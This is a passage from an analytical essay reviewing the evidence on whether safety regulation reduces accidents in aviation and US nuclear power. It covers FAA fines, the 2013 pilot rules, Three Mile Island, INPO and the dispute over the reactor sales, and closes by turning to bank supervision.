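The fines were small, with a median of $15,750 and an average of 0.18% of an airline's revenue. In fiscal years 1990 to 1996, inspectors recorded a problem in 4.2% of inspections, and the FAA opened an enforcement case on fewer than a third of those problems. Funari's result therefore provides little evidence about the effect of inspections or of the threat of losing a certificate. But it resembles the finding from coal mines in the 1970s that fines had a negligible effect while inspections reduced injuries.

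The lawsuit estimate has a different weakness. People sue after an accident, which Funari argues avoids the targeting problem, but this timing can produce a negative association even if lawsuits change nothing. Suppose that in 40 quarters an airline has one crash, which injures 100 people, and no other injuries, for an average of 2.5 injuries per quarter. The victims sue within weeks, and nobody is hurt in the next quarter. A model that compares the airline with its own average then finds 2.5 fewer injuries after the lawsuits. This could explain why lawsuits were associated with fewer injuries but not with fewer events, since the number of events varies much less from quarter to quarter. The data also leave out every suit that stayed in a state court.

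In another chapter, Funari examined 55 press releases in which the FAA announced fines. Airline shares as a whole fell by 0.06% to 0.09%, but the fined airline's shares did not fall relative to those of other airlines. Funari takes this as a sign that publicity deters the whole industry. That would fit Johnson's results on OSHA's press releases. But Johnson measured violations and accidents, whereas a small movement in share prices is weak evidence about safety.

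### Ratings and audits of foreign authorities

*Airline Safety*, an early statistical comparison, found that the accident records of US domestic airlines differed by less than chance alone would produce, while the differences among international airlines were large. International comparisons therefore give researchers more variation to explain. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker (2025), in *Flying safe*, used data from 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. After allowing for airlines' financial health, they found that airlines had better safety records in countries with stricter legal regulation and stronger law enforcement.

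Other differences between countries could produce this association. Countries with strict laws are often also rich, with newer aircraft, more experienced pilots and better airports. The study also does not isolate the effect of any particular aviation oversight programme.

Two programmes could allow a sharper test of how regulation affects accident rates. The FAA rates foreign aviation authorities on whether they meet international standards, and airlines from countries that fail cannot add new services to the United States. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well its member states oversee their own airlines. A difference-in-differences study could compare the change in accident rates after an FAA downgrade or ICAO audit with the change over the same period in countries that had not recently had one. Khadivar and colleagues did not do this kind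 of study and give no estimate for either programme.

The effect of a downgrade would be harder to study than the effect of an audit. The FAA downgrades a country because it has found weak oversight there, and the country's accident rate may already have been rising, or may be about to return to normal after a bad spell. The downgrade also affects where the country's airlines can fly, so it changes their exposure to accidents as well as their safety. Audits cover member states generally, so their timing might depend less on recent accidents. But many countries have few flights, so a single crash can determine whether they seem to have improved.

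### The 2013 pilot rules

In 2009, pilot error caused a regional airliner crash that killed 50 people. The next year, Congress passed a law that required longer rest periods for pilots and raised the flight time they needed for certification sixfold, to 1,500 hours. The rules took effect in 2013. Alexander Luttmann and Cody Nehiba estimated how the rules affected fares and flights, and the University of California, Irvine reported their results in *Stricter FAA regulations on pilots linked to higher fares, fewer flights* (2018).

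Nonstop round-trip fares rose by 6% to 8%, or roughly $27 to $37, and regional and low-cost airlines scheduled 3% to 6% fewer departures on each route. Fares also rose at large airlines, even though they already mostly followed similar working-hours rules. Luttmann and Nehiba attribute this partly to weaker competition from the smaller airlines. These figures are for the law as a whole and do not separate the effect of the experience requirement from that of the rest periods.

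The university's account contains no comparable figure for accidents. Nehiba said that it is challenging to measure any improvement in safety accurately because accidents are so rare in the United States. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, US airlines had two fatal accidents in 2013, with nine deaths, and none in 2014, but the rate of all accidents rose slightly. Neither change is sound evidence of whether the rules worked. Fatal accidents had also fluctuated long before the rules existed, from six in 2001 to none in 2002 and two in 2003.

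A better study would compare regional airlines, which the law affected most, with large airlines, which had to change less. But fatal accidents are so rare across the industry that the study could detect only a very large effect. It would also need to count road deaths, because if higher fares and cancelled flights make people drive, extra deaths on the road could offset some of the lives saved in the air. For routes that commuter airlines took over from jets after 1978, Oster and Zorn estimated 1.9 to 2.3 deaths per million passenger trips by car, compared with 0.87 on the larger commuter airlines.

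### Voluntary reporting and safety management systems

Pilots and airlines voluntarily report their own mistakes and near misses to the authorities, a system some writers would like to copy for AI. The FAA encourages this by taking self-reporting into account when it decides how to respond to a violation. Funari gives this policy as one reason 53% of enforcement cases in fiscal years 1993 to 2003 ended in milder measures such as a warning notice or a letter of correction.

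None of the studies above estimates how many accidents such reporting prevents. The number of reports doesn't measure this well, because a scheme that works well brings in more of them. Rose found several signs that changes in reporting affect airline incident counts, though not by testing the voluntary schemes themselves. In the mid-1980s, new software began to report automatically when aircraft flew too close together, and the number of recorded near-collisions appeared to rise as a result. International flights had only 1% to 5% of the reported incidents that Rose's model predicted for similar domestic flights, probably partly because the FAA had more difficulty detecting unreported incidents abroad. Rose also warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents than careless ones, which would make the careful ones look worse.

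Accident records are much more reliable than incident reports, but accidents are far rarer. In Rose's sample, airlines reported 87 incidents per million departures in the early and mid-1980s and had 3 accidents per million. A researcher who uses incidents therefore has almost 30 times as many observations, but cannot easily tell a change in safety from a change in reporting.

Safety management systems are difficult to evaluate because of selection. They build planned procedures for finding and reducing hazards into an airline's everyday management. American airlines could adopt them voluntarily before the FAA made them compulsory for scheduled carriers in a 2015 rule. Early adopters may have had more money to spend on safety, and Rose's results on profits suggest that money alone could make a difference. Comparing each airline with its own past would remove the fixed differences between airlines.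 But the average airline in Funari's data had less than one accident a year, so a single accident shortly before or after adoption could reverse the result.

The FAA made a similar change to its own inspections in 1998, when it introduced a system that evaluates an airline's management and safety culture as well as its compliance with particular rules. Injuries and events declined in the years after 2001. Funari's dissertation lists the new inspections as one possible cause, along with better safety technology and the economic downturn, which may have driven some of the less safe airlines out of business. It does not estimate how much each contributed.

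## Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

Serious reactor accidents are even rarer than airline crashes. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) reports that in 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated a 12% chance of a severe or catastrophic accident at an American plant in the next 20 years. Twenty years without such an accident would be the most likely outcome whether or not a reform halved that risk to about 6%. Researchers therefore study precursor events, which are minor and more frequent failures such as emergency shutdowns. These became much rarer after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the cause is hard to identify because the regulator, the industry and the plants' own staff all changed their practices at about the same time.

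### Stricter licensing, a new regulator and an accident

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) uses records from the period to show that the commission's licensing became much stricter from about 1970. A utility needed a construction permit to build a plant and an operating licence to run it, and the commission reviewed the second application while builders finished the work. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the commission had to write its own environmental impact statements. Licensing then stopped for 18 months. Operating-licence reviews averaged 21 months for licences issued before the ruling and 82 months for applications filed after it. The ruling cannot explain all of the delay, because construction permits were already taking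 longer in the late 1960s and operating-licence reviews kept getting longer through the 1970s.

In 1972 the commission began long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which keep a reactor's core from melting in an accident. Critics accused it of suppressing its own engineers' doubts. The damage to its credibility helped persuade Congress to abolish it and give its regulatory work to a new agency, the NRC, which opened in 1975.

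On 28 March 1979, equipment faults and operator errors partly melted the core of one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Over the following year the NRC told utilities to redesign control rooms and train operators better, and it stepped up inspections. It later kept some plants shut for years. The utilities responded to the accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants, accredits their training and shares lessons among them. Rust and Rothwell note that every utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980. By 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million.

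None of the studies below measures the effect of founding the NRC. Their American plant records begin in 1975 or later, so they include no years under its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, for comparison.

### Licensing reviews and reportable events

Benson asked whether the reactors that went through longer reviews were safer. Benson measured safety by the number of event reports that a plant files with the NRC each month. Plants must file one when, for example, a safety system fails, the reactor shuts down unexpectedly or radiation escapes above the permitted level. The analysis covers 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020. It starts in 1984 because the NRC made the reporting criteria uniform that year, whereas each plant's licence had previously set its own.

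The regression is a Poisson model, like the one that Rose used for airline accidents. In its fullest version,

expected reports per month = (months of operating-licence review)^−0.41 × other factors

The exponent means that a 1% longer review goes with about 0.4% fewer reports. The average review became almost four times as long after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, a difference that goes with 42% fewer reports. The model also controls for factors including the reactor's age and size, its builders' experience, the politics of its state and whether its owner is a regulated utility. It gives each year its own average, so it compares reactors of similar age at the same date. The 95% interval for the exponent, calculated from the published t-statistic, runs from about −0.62 to −0.20. Benson's alternative versions of the model give estimates of the exponent from −0.27 to −0.51.

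Benson states that the data and methods do not answer the question "with credible causal identification". The commission did not set the length of reviews at random, and each reactor has only one review, so the model cannot compare a reactor with its own past. An instrumental variable might have helped, and Benson considered several. Interest rates and growth in electricity demand led some utilities to slow their projects, but these have nothing to do with how closely the regulator examined a plant. State politics predicted the state's involvement in licensing too weakly.

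The estimate could be biased in either direction. A badly built plant might get a longer review and still have more failures later, which would hide some of the benefit of scrutiny. Some reviews, though, were long only because construction was slow. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, the owner suspended construction after applying for the operating licences, and the months of waiting count as review time. Benson checked for this by allowing for each plant's construction time and cost. The estimate stayed at −0.40, with an interval from −0.66 to −0.13, which makes slow construction a less likely explanation.

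Later safety shows no association with the length of the construction-permit review, the number of documents the state government filed in the proceedings, or the number of times the utility amended its safety reports. Benson suggests that operating-licence reviews dealt with matters specific to one plant, such as its operating limits, while the main improvements in design applied to every reactor. The new rules on emergency cooling, for instance, covered even reactors that already had licences. A comparison between reactors cannot detect even a large benefit from a rule that applies to all of them.

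Licensing also can't explain most of the improvement in the record. The typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, even though its licensing history had not changed. Some of that decline may be due to a 2001 change in what the NRC required plants to report, but most of it came earlier.

### The risk of an unplanned shutdown

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, estimated how the risk of an unplanned shutdown changed after the Three Mile Island accident. They studied shutdowns because these are harder to overlook than the smaller failures in event reports. Their data covered 5,349 operating spells (periods of running between shutdowns) at 47 plants from 1976 to 1991. More than 70% of unplanned shutdowns began with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power strains the equipment and gives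 the safety systems another chance to fail, so frequent scrams make a serious accident more likely.

Counting shutdowns per plant per year would be misleading. Plants spent more time out of service after 1979, and a reactor that is not running cannot shut down unexpectedly. The risk also varies within a spell. It is high in the first days after a restart, then drops, and rises again if the reactor runs for a long time. A hazard model allows for both problems. The hazard is the risk of an unplanned shutdown at a given moment, for a reactor that has kept running until then. In this study, it takes the form

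hazard on day t = h₀(t) × exp(a + b·x)

Here h₀(t) is the pattern of risk over a spell, which the model assumes is the same for every plant. The term a is the level of risk at a given plant in a given period, and x describes the plant's recent maintenance, such as the time since refuelling and the length of the last shutdown. If a spell ended in a planned shutdown, the model uses it only as evidence that nothing went wrong up to that day. Dividing the hazard in one period by the hazard in another cancels h₀(t) and leaves the change in risk.

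| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk of an unplanned shutdown (1976–79 = 1) | 1 | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.87) | 0.51 (0.46 to 0.56) |
| Average operating spell | 26 days | 33 days | 53 days |
| Shutdowns due to operator error, share of all | 9.9% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Shutdowns due to equipment failure, share of all | 59.3% | 51.5% | 47.2% |

The average risk fell by half, and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out chance. The decline was significant at 27 of the 47 plants, and no plant had a significant increase. A rough calculation from the lower rows of the table shows that, per day of running, shutdowns due to operator error fell by about 76% between the first period and the last, and shutdowns due to equipment failure fell by about 61%. There were eight times as many training staff in 1989 as in 1979, and the larger fall in operator error is what we would expect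 if the extra training worked. But equipment failures fell nearly as much, so training was probably not the only cause.

The biggest improvements came at the plants with the worst records before the accident. David and colleagues take this as a sign that the reforms worked, because the NRC and INPO would have concentrated on those plants. It could also be regression to the mean, since some of the worst plants had just had a few bad years. The researchers reject this explanation because the best plants did not get worse, but that doesn't rule it out. If the true risk halved everywhere and the best plants had been partly lucky before, their measured risk would fall by less than half or stay about the same, which is roughly what happened at several of them. Regression to the mean is less likely to explain the halving of the average, because the sample includes every sizeable plant operating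 before 1976, not just the bad ones.

A more serious problem is that unplanned shutdowns may not be a good guide to the risk of a major accident. The plant with the lowest risk by this measure in 1976–79, at a quarter of the average, was the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island. It had the same cooling-valve flaw that played a major part in the accident at the neighboring reactor.

### The NRC, INPO and learning

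Rust and Rothwell treat the accident as a natural experiment that made regulation suddenly and permanently stricter. They report that the NRC issued about one fine for every ten plants in 1979, one for every two in 1980 and one per plant by 1989. The typical refuelling shutdown lasted 8.3 weeks in 1974–78 and 14.7 weeks in 1983, and the industry blamed the increase on the extra inspections and maintenance that the NRC required.

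The researchers mainly study how this affected profits. In their model, a plant's operator decides each month whether to run the reactor, stop it for maintenance or refuelling, or close it for good. Continuing to run it earns money now but increases the risk of a forced shutdown later. The researchers estimated the profits and costs that would make operators' actual choices the best plan, separately for the years before 1980 and after 1983. After the accident, operators behaved as if running a reactor imprudently had become much more expensive. The model also reproduces the change from refuelling every 12 months to every 18. The researchers estimate that owners' expected profits from existing plants fell by more than 90%, although falling fossil fuel prices also made nuclear power less competitive in these years.

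But every American plant came under the stricter regime after Three Mile Island, so there is no comparison group, and researchers can only compare plants before and after the accident. Rust and Rothwell quote a National Research Council report that automatic scrams fell from 7.4 per plant in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990, but they consider it practically impossible to isolate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's contribution to safety from a time series. They also contradict themselves on forced shutdowns, writing in the introduction that plants spent a larger share of their time in them after the accident but describing a decline in a later section.

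The effects of the NRC and INPO are even harder to separate. The NRC's new requirements and INPO's membership both spread to the whole industry within about two years of the accident. Both organisations explicitly aimed to reduce scrams and pressed for better training. When Congress called for training standards in 1982, the NRC let INPO write the criteria and accredit the programmes, according to the National Academies' *The Regulatory Environment*. The panel that wrote it in the late 1980s knew of no research on whether detailed NRC rules or self-regulation produced more safety. To tell their effects apart, a researcher would need plants subject to only one of the two organisations, and there were none.

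State price regulation also makes the effect of safety regulation harder to isolate. In the 1980s, the state commissions that set electricity prices refused to let utilities charge customers for about $14 billion of nuclear costs. By 1992, the commissions ran more than 20 schemes that gave plant owners a financial reason to run their reactors better. An owner who loses money every time a reactor stops may reduce scrams without pressure from a safety regulator.

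David and colleagues argue against one rival explanation, that plants were simply gaining experience. Earlier research found that improvement from experience slows sharply after a plant's first decade. At these plants, improvement sped up in the second decade, when the reforms, many of which took years to complete, should have begun to take full effect. This is fair evidence that the plants' own experience was not the main cause. It does not rule out better technology, such as more reliable fuel rods, or lessons that one plant learned from another. Passing on such lessons was part of INPO's job, though, so that kind of learning is not really a rival explanation to INPO.

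Another approach is to look for something that affects only the NRC. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that American plants farther from their NRC regional office have more safety incidents. INPO membership doesn't depend on that distance, so the result suggests that the NRC's own monitoring reduces incidents. But remote plants may differ in other ways, such as by finding it harder to recruit experienced staff. The estimate also covers only the effect of added monitoring, not the effect of the whole regulatory regime.

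### What backs INPO's record

INPO's supporters credit it with much of the improvement. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, concludes in the slides *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that "self regulation works". The slides report that automatic emergency shutdowns (scrams) at a typical plant fell from seven a year in the 1980s to zero by 2011. Over the same period, plants' output rose from 63% to 91% of their maximum, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

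The slides cite no data source and no comparison group. The National Research Council's figures confirm the fall in scrams, with a similar starting point and most of the same decline. They date the rate of seven a year to 1980 and show that scrams had fallen by almost four-fifths by 1990. During INPO's first decade, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also imposed retrofits, long shutdowns and rising fines, so either INPO or the regulator could explain the decline.

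Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, an article for E&E News, points out that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding. This record suggests that plants became safer, but not conclusively, and it doesn't show who made them safer. Wallace counts 400 reactor-years of American operation before Three Mile Island, and about 100 reactors have run in a typical year since then, for a total of roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the risk had never changed, there would still be about an 8% chance that the only accident came in the first 400. The accident also determined when INPO began, so the general problem of evaluating reforms that follow disasters applies here too.

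Camacho also mentions 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Every American nuclear utility had belonged to INPO since 1980, so there were no American non-members to use as a comparison group.

A better reason to believe that INPO has some effect is that its members have a good deal to lose by ignoring it. Its inspection teams include staff from other plants, and INPO reports the results to the inspected plant's chief executive. Its ratings affect whether a plant can get insurance and how much it pays, and pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Keeping the ratings confidential may make plants more candid, but it also prevents researchers from testing whether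 a bad rating leads to fewer scrams.

Camacho reported in April 2026 that several nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as 2026. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Most of these firms have never built a reactor, and INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors.

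The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and Nieh has defended this by citing the industry's own safety culture. The NRC still works closely with INPO, which wrote the part on the industry's safety work in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

If some start-ups stay out of INPO, the United States will have reactor operators outside the organisation for the first time since 1980. They would be a poor comparison group because they would differ from members in technology, experience and attitude to oversight, and a handful of new reactors would take many years to produce enough events to analyse. The cut in NRC inspections could be more informative, provided the agency reduces them at some plants before others and does not choose the safest plants to go first.

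### Risk assessments, local monitors and missed violations

Some researchers have avoided these problems by studying one measure at a time. *Managing Safety-Related Disruptions* examines probabilistic risk assessment, a method of tracing the combinations of failures and mistakes that could cause a severe accident and estimating how likely each one is. The NRC required every operator to carry out this assessment under Generic Letter 88-20. The study uses more than 25,000 monthly event reports from 101 American reactors between 1985 and 1998. After an operator submitted its assessment, its reactors had 8% to 27% fewer safety-related disruptions a month. The rate at which the same kind of event recurred fell by 42%, which may mean staff had become better at learning from failures.

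The model compares each reactor with its own past and allows for time trends, so its estimates depend on whether those trends are right. Benson's data show event reports falling fairly steadily across the industry from 1986 to 1995, and any part of this decline that the trends miss would look like a benefit of the assessments. Operators that had finished an assessment before the NRC's instruction also kept improving between 1990 and 1995. The study suggests that they gained from revisiting their assessments, but they would also have kept improving if all plants were improving for other reasons. A reduction near 8%, the lower end of the range, seems more plausible than one of 27%.

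Researchers can test a much softer measure in France, where every civil nuclear site has a local commission of elected officials and other informed residents. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) explain in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* that the commissions can investigate safety questions and inform the public, but have no power over the plant's managers. The national safety authority sets the standards and carries out the audits. The departments, a level of French local government, help fund the commissions, so researchers can compare the commissions' budgets with incidents.

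Plants report their own incidents, so the reporting effect is a problem here too. In *Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, an early version of the work, Bizet found that plants reported significantly fewer incidents when their commissions had larger budgets, and warned that both more transparency and more effort on safety could explain this. A department might also give more money to the commission of a plant that already worried people. Bizet argued that a plant's reporting was unlikely to affect sudden budget changes, which would make those changes a fairer test.

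The later study, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2020), uses records of French plants' deviations from safety, radiological and environmental standards since 1978. It finds that local monitoring significantly improved compliance with the reporting rules but had little or no direct effect on safety. The result applies only to monitors that lack enforcement powers and work alongside a regulator that has them. It does not show what the national authority contributes. Better reports might also still improve safety gradually if engineers learn from them.

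Inspections have a reporting problem of their own, because inspectors miss things. The GAO counted 12,170 violations that the NRC found at nuclear plants between the fiscal years 1981 and 1986. How many there really were depends on the share that inspectors detected:

violations recorded = violations present × share detected

Recorded violations can mislead when inspectors differ in how many they detect. Suppose one plant has 10 violations and its inspector detects 80% of them, while a second plant has 15 and its inspector detects 40%. The records would show 8 violations at the first plant and 6 at the second, so the plant with more violations would look safer.

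Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to model the number of violations at each plant as a Poisson process. The model allows for inspectors missing violations, and for missed violations still being there at the next inspection. It could be used to rank plants by how prone they were to violations and to study how detection rates varied. It does not estimate how much inspections reduced accidents.

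The same correction matters for judging the years after Three Mile Island. The Los Angeles Times' *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (1991) reported that the number of violations that led to fines stayed fairly constant from year to year, even though the industry and the NRC both said that conditions had improved over the previous decade. They could have been right, because the number of fines might not have changed if plants broke fewer rules while inspectors got better at catching violations.

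## The sale of American reactors and the dispute over its effect on safety

The reforms after Three Mile Island applied to every American plant, which left researchers without a comparison group. Two decades later, a change in ownership affected only some plants. Between 1999 and 2007, price-regulated utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers, which sell electricity in competitive wholesale markets. The NRC continued to regulate safety at all 103. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, treated the sales as a natural experiment and found that safety improved at the sold reactors. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the most important safety measure and found a much smaller effect, which disappears when the data for 2008 and 2009 are excluded.

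### Why the owners' incentives changed

A traditional American electric utility is a local monopoly, and a state commission sets its prices to cover its costs plus a return on its investment. Benson (2019) explains in *Unbundling the Atom* that the utility's profit therefore depends on how much capital it has invested and hardly at all on how well it runs its plants. In the late 1990s, a number of states opened electricity generation to competition, and some forced utilities to sell their power plants.

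Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour and spends $10 of that on fuel. Each day out of service costs an independent owner 1,000 × 24 × $40, or $960,000. A price-regulated utility has to buy or generate replacement power, but it can usually recover the expense from its customers. In practice, the incentive schemes that state commissions already ran probably reduced this difference.

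Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. The NRC commissioned *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (Bier, Joosten and colleagues, 2001), which looked for lessons in American aviation and railways and in British nuclear power. According to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, a trade-press article on what appears to be the same study, the researchers found no widespread safety lapses but did see risks during the transition.

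The sales clearly increased how much the reactors ran. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) associates deregulation and the mergers that came with it with a 10% increase in operating efficiency, mostly because reactors stopped less often and for shorter periods. It values the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) repeats the analysis with more years of data and other specifications, and still finds the gain.

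Benson extended the comparison to nearly all the world's reactors and found large improvements in reliability in the United States and Canada but modest ones or none elsewhere. The countries with little or no improvement included some that had liberalised their electricity markets earlier and more fully, so competition alone evidently doesn't guarantee more reliable reactors.

### Hausman's comparison

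Hausman used difference-in-differences. A regression of this kind usually takes the form

unsafe events at reactor i in quarter t = reactor effect + quarter effect + b × sold + error

where "sold" is 0 until the reactor changes hands and 1 afterwards. The first two terms allow for lasting differences between reactors and for changes that affected all of them in the same quarter. A negative b means that events fell more at the sold reactors than at the others. The quarter effect matters a good deal here because the whole industry was improving. Benson reports that the average refuelling outage shortened from 80 days in 1997 to 33 in 2017.

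In her summary of the research for the London School of Economics, Hausman reports that four measures fell at the sold reactors. A sale could also affect each of them for reasons that have little to do with how carefully the reactors are run.

| Measure | What it records | How a sale could change it without better safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction | Fewer outages mean fewer restarts, when reactors are most likely to fail |
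| Fires | Fires at the plant | A new owner may report differently |
| Escalated enforcement | The NRC's more serious enforcement actions | Inspectors may watch a new owner more closely, which would raise the count |
| Radiation exposure | Doses that employees receive | Shorter outages leave less time for work near radioactive equipment |

She describes the estimates as "noisy" because unsafe events are infrequent, but says they are robust to a number of specifications. The agreement between four measures is somewhat reassuring, but less so than if the measures were independent, because one incident can count in more than one of them. For example, a fire may force a reactor to shut down and later lead to a penalty.

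The increase in output makes the result more impressive, because the sold reactors had more running time in which to fail. If a reactor runs for 80% of the year and has 0.8 initiating events in that time, its rate is 1 per year of running. If a new owner runs it for 88% of the year and it still has 0.8 events, the rate falls to 0.91. Counting events per calendar year would show no change, while dividing by running time would show a 9% improvement.

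But running time is also an imperfect measure of exposure, because David and colleagues found that risk is high just after a restart. A reactor that stops less often spends fewer days in the risky period after a restart. This does reduce risk, but it doesn't show that the new owner maintains the equipment better.

### Whether the unsold reactors are a fair comparison

The reactors that were sold were not chosen at random. Berthelemy and Söderberg, in *Measuring the effect of government interventions*, criticize most earlier work on restructuring for not fully dealing with this. They cite research showing that states with high electricity prices were more likely to deregulate. A troubled nuclear plant can be a reason for high prices, so the reactors sold may have included some that were about to recover from a bad period anyway. Hausman's controls for technology and size would not account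 for that. Examining trends before the sales would help, and Hausman plots the gap between sold and unsold reactors before and after the sale date.

Berthelemy and Söderberg used an instrumental variable. They modelled how likely each state was to restructure over time and used the prediction in place of the state's actual decision. In yearly data from 1994 to 2011, selling reactors reduced the share of time they were unavailable by substantially more than earlier studies had found. Opening a wholesale market had no significant effect by itself. These estimates are for outages and don't measure safety directly, but they fit Hausman's account, in which a reactor improves when its owner keeps the extra revenue. They would also fit the explanation that sold reactors improved because they joined large, experienced fleets. Buyers often already ran other reactors, and by 2011 the three largest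 companies controlled more than a third of American nuclear capacity.

Berthelemy and Söderberg point out that owners of unsold reactors could learn from the sold ones through joint shareholders or industry associations. INPO existed partly to spread such lessons. If the new owners found a better way to maintain pumps and the other owners copied it, the difference between sold and unsold reactors would understate what the sales achieved. Baker and colleagues' warning about changes that arrive at different dates also applies, because the sales were spread over eight years.

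### The reanalysis by Lei and Tsai

Lei and Tsai studied initiating events, which they define as unplanned emergency shutdowns and describe as a primary measure of reactor safety. After they corrected several problems of data and method in research on deregulation and safety, the estimated effect of the sales was much smaller and less significant. The effect became "robustly insignificant" both when they used only data from before 2008 and when they left out only 2008 and 2009. These two checks differ only if the data continue beyond 2009, so including the later years apparently did not restore the effect.

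The loss of two years of data is unlikely to fully explain why the result is insignificant. The median sale took place in 2001, so there are about eight years of data after a typical sale, up to the end of 2009. Dropping two of the eight would increase the standard error by at most about 15% if the events are spread fairly evenly. An estimate three standard errors from zero would still be about 2.6 standard errors away. So either the corrected estimate was already close to the threshold of significance, or much of the effect came from those two years.

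Two unusual years can easily have this much influence when the events are rare. Suppose that every reactor averages one initiating event a year and the sales make no difference at all. With 48 sold reactors and 55 others, the gap between the two groups' averages in any one year has a standard error of

√(1/48 + 1/55) ≈ 0.20 events per reactor.

The standard error of the gap is 0.14 over two years and 0.07 over eight. In a given pair of years, there is about a one in 40 chance that the sold reactors would have at least 0.27 fewer events each per year by luck alone. If that happened once and the groups were level in the other six years, the average gap over the eight would be about 0.07, or one standard error. Luck in two years could therefore turn an estimate of 1.2 standard errors, too small to publish as a finding, into one of 2.2. It could happen in any of the seven pairs of consecutive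 years, so the chance of it happening at least once is higher than one in 40.

The effect in 2008 and 2009 may still have been real. If Hausman is right that owners take more care when a shutdown costs them more, the effect should have been larger in 2008, when wholesale electricity prices were high, than in 2009, when they fell steeply along with the price of natural gas. Estimating the effect separately for each year would be a reasonable test.

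How researchers classify events can matter as much as which years they include. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Events* describes how reviewers examine each unexpected reactor trip, categorize it by what started it, and mark whether certain other risky events occurred during the sequence. A trip counts only if it is unplanned and begins while the reactor is producing heat. Including or excluding one borderline case can matter when there are only a few dozen events, though it makes little difference among thousands.

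Researchers also have to decide when a reactor counts as sold. Benson distinguishes reactors whose owners have no regulated business in the area from those that a utility has moved into a legally separate subsidiary. Benson also had to choose a rule for reforms that took effect in the middle of a month. If a coding error dates a sale a month too early, a failure in the week before the actual sale counts against the new owner.

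### Hausman's reply and the state of the dispute

Directly after Lei and Tsai's article, *Energy Economics* published *Comment*, a two-page response in which Hausman (2019) addresses the issues they raised. The exchange did not produce an estimate that a reader could quote as the effect of the sales on safety.

None of Hausman's four measures showed the deterioration in safety that some policymakers feared, even though the reactors were running more. Lei and Tsai argue that the benefit is small or absent, but they don't dispute that finding or conclude that the sales did harm. But an estimate that is statistically indistinguishable from zero can still be consistent with a modest increase in risk, and an average over many years could hide a brief increase just after a reactor was sold.

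Lei and Tsai show that the improvement in initiating events is too fragile to support a confident claim that the sales made reactors safer. Their critique covers only that measure, but it probably also affects Hausman's combined results, because her graph of unsafe events adds together initiating events, fires and escalated enforcement, and such a total mostly reflects the most common kind. The dispute does not involve the radiation figures, but they are weaker evidence about the risk of a major accident.

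Hausman calls a catastrophic event the most important risk and says that it cannot be measured directly. Her conclusions assume that reactors with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a disaster. But an owner who loses almost a million dollars a day in a shutdown has a strong reason to prevent the small failures that cause shutdowns, and much less reason to act on a rare fault that never interrupts production.

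### The regulator behind the incentive

Hausman's explanation can be written as a condition. An owner who cares only about profit pays for extra maintenance if

cost of the maintenance < reduction in the chance of a failure × (lost profit + repair bill + liability)

Selling power at market prices increases the lost profit, which makes more maintenance worthwhile. But the law limits an owner's liability for a catastrophe, so the last term leaves out most of the harm to the public. Hausman concludes that private incentives are inadequate and that nuclear plants always need stringent safety regulation.

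The lost profit depends partly on the NRC. If an owner knows that the agency will close an unsafe plant for months, the owner has a financial reason to maintain it before anything breaks. Without that threat, high electricity prices could encourage an owner to keep a reactor running when it should stop for checks. Hausman therefore says that her result might no longer hold if safety regulation became less strict. She adds that it may not hold at a plant about to close permanently, because its owner has few future profits to protect and could skip repairs.

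Like the deregulation of air fares, the sales do not test what safety regulation achieves, because the NRC oversaw both groups of reactors throughout. At most, they show that ending price regulation did not visibly make reactors less safe under a regulator that could shut down plants. Testing whether the owners would have been as careful without the NRC would require commercial reactors outside its authority, and the United States has none.

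## Bank supervision and bank failures

American power reactors have always had a federal safety regulator, but in the mid-1980s nearly 500 savings institutions in five states had almost no supervisors for about two years. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated this as a natural experiment and found that less oversight led to riskier lending and higher odds of failure. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that strict supervision during the 2008 financial crisis also led to more failures. The two results are compatible because American supervisors usually decide when a bank fails.

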